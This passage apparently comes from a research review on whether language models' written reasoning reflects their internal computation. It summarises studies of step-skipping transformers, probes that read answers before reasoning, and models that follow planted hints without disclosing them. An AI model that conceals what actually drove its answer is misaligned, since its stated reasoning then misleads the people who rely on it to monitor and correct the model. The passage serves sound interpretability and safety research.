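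They also take the nearly identical reconstruction errors for right and wrong hints as proof of a general mechanism for concealment, but a new format could explain them too. A second model, trained on the same hints but free to mention them, would help separate the effect of concealment from that of the format. The transcoders also don't show whether the model had the hinted answer ready before it reasoned. It may well have, since it only had to copy the answer from the prompt.

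Features that appear after post-training may be real without affecting the task. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths using GRPO. They used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn features from two models together. Some features specific to the trained version reappeared across analyses with different random seeds, but removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with a random control of the same size.

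### How small transformers come to skip a step

Researchers who train small models from scratch can control what makes reasoning useful to follow. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained three-layer transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some training examples, they replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the original answer. In others, they changed one of the first two numbers in the question.

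Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the written step and $v$ the correct value of an expression. If $\hat a(q,s)$ is the model's answer, the two extreme ways of answering are

$$\text{stepwise: } \hat a(q,s)=v(s), \qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat a(q,s)=v(q)$$

If someone changes the written step to 20 − 19, a stepwise model answers 1, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

When the written step is corrupted in 10 percent of training examples and the question in 1 percent, a model that follows the step is wrong about 10 percent of the time, while one that calculates from the question is wrong only about 1 percent of the time. Even so, the models first learned to follow the step, presumably because that takes one operation instead of two. Their predictions then became very uncertain whenever the question and the step disagreed, and finally they learned to skip the step. When the noise levels were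 reversed, they kept following the step.

Training on clean data also produced stepwise reasoning, although skipping steps would have fitted that data just as well. When the researchers made the question harder to solve in one go, it took more noise to make the models skip steps. This suggests that the quality of reasoning in the training data can determine whether a model uses its own reasoning, without a reward for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, though. They also examined the model as it gave its answer, so a skip-step model may do the whole calculation at that point rather than before it writes the step.

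In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) tested which layers a probe could read the answer from. They trained 12-layer transformers on made-up facts and asked, for example, which of several people was tallest. One version gave only the answer, and the other listed the heights first. In the answer-only version, the probe could not read the answer in the early layers, but its accuracy rose through the middle layers and peaked near the output. In the version that listed the heights, its accuracy was high at every layer.

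The heights were already in the context when the researchers took that second reading, so it gives no information about the state before the first step.

Pengmei and colleagues also found the opposite order during training. At first, their models often gave right answers after wrong steps, and the steps and answers agreed only later. Their training data contained no deliberate errors in the steps, which probably explains much of the difference. Their measure is also looser, because it counts any correct answer that follows an incorrect step as unfaithful. For example, a model that gets the shortest person's height slightly wrong can still use its list to find the tallest.

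### When the text changes and the probe does not

Disclosure of hints can change during ordinary post-training too. Arav Dhoot planted wrong answers in prompts for successive Olmo 3 checkpoints and reported the results in a 2026 LessWrong post. After supervised fine-tuning, 43 percent of the responses that followed the planted answer did not disclose its influence. The share rose above half after DPO and stayed there after reinforcement learning. In the same model family, the results of Dalton's carry probes changed little between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the two studies used different tasks, and a probe for carries can't show whether the model had settled on a planted answer.

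*Why2Speak* comes closer to the missing comparison, because its probes were used to predict the model's final decision before it reasoned. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One version was trained with reinforcement learning to make correct decisions, and another also earned a bonus when cutting its reasoning short would have changed the decision. Before the reasoning, probes on the original model and both trained versions predicted the decision about as well as probes trained on shuffled labels.

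This can't show whether a faithfulness reward removes early decisions, because the original model had no readable early decision to remove. The training also hardly changed how well the model decided. A version fine-tuned to give only its decision did have a readable decision at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the decision was the next word.

If faithfulness training improves a model's text but doesn't change the results of a probe at the colon, the model probably still contains the information the probe detects, but may no longer rely on it. Dalton's results can't show whether it does, because the interventions failed and the training wasn't aimed at faithfulness. They do show that reasoning text can improve without such training while probe results stay stable.
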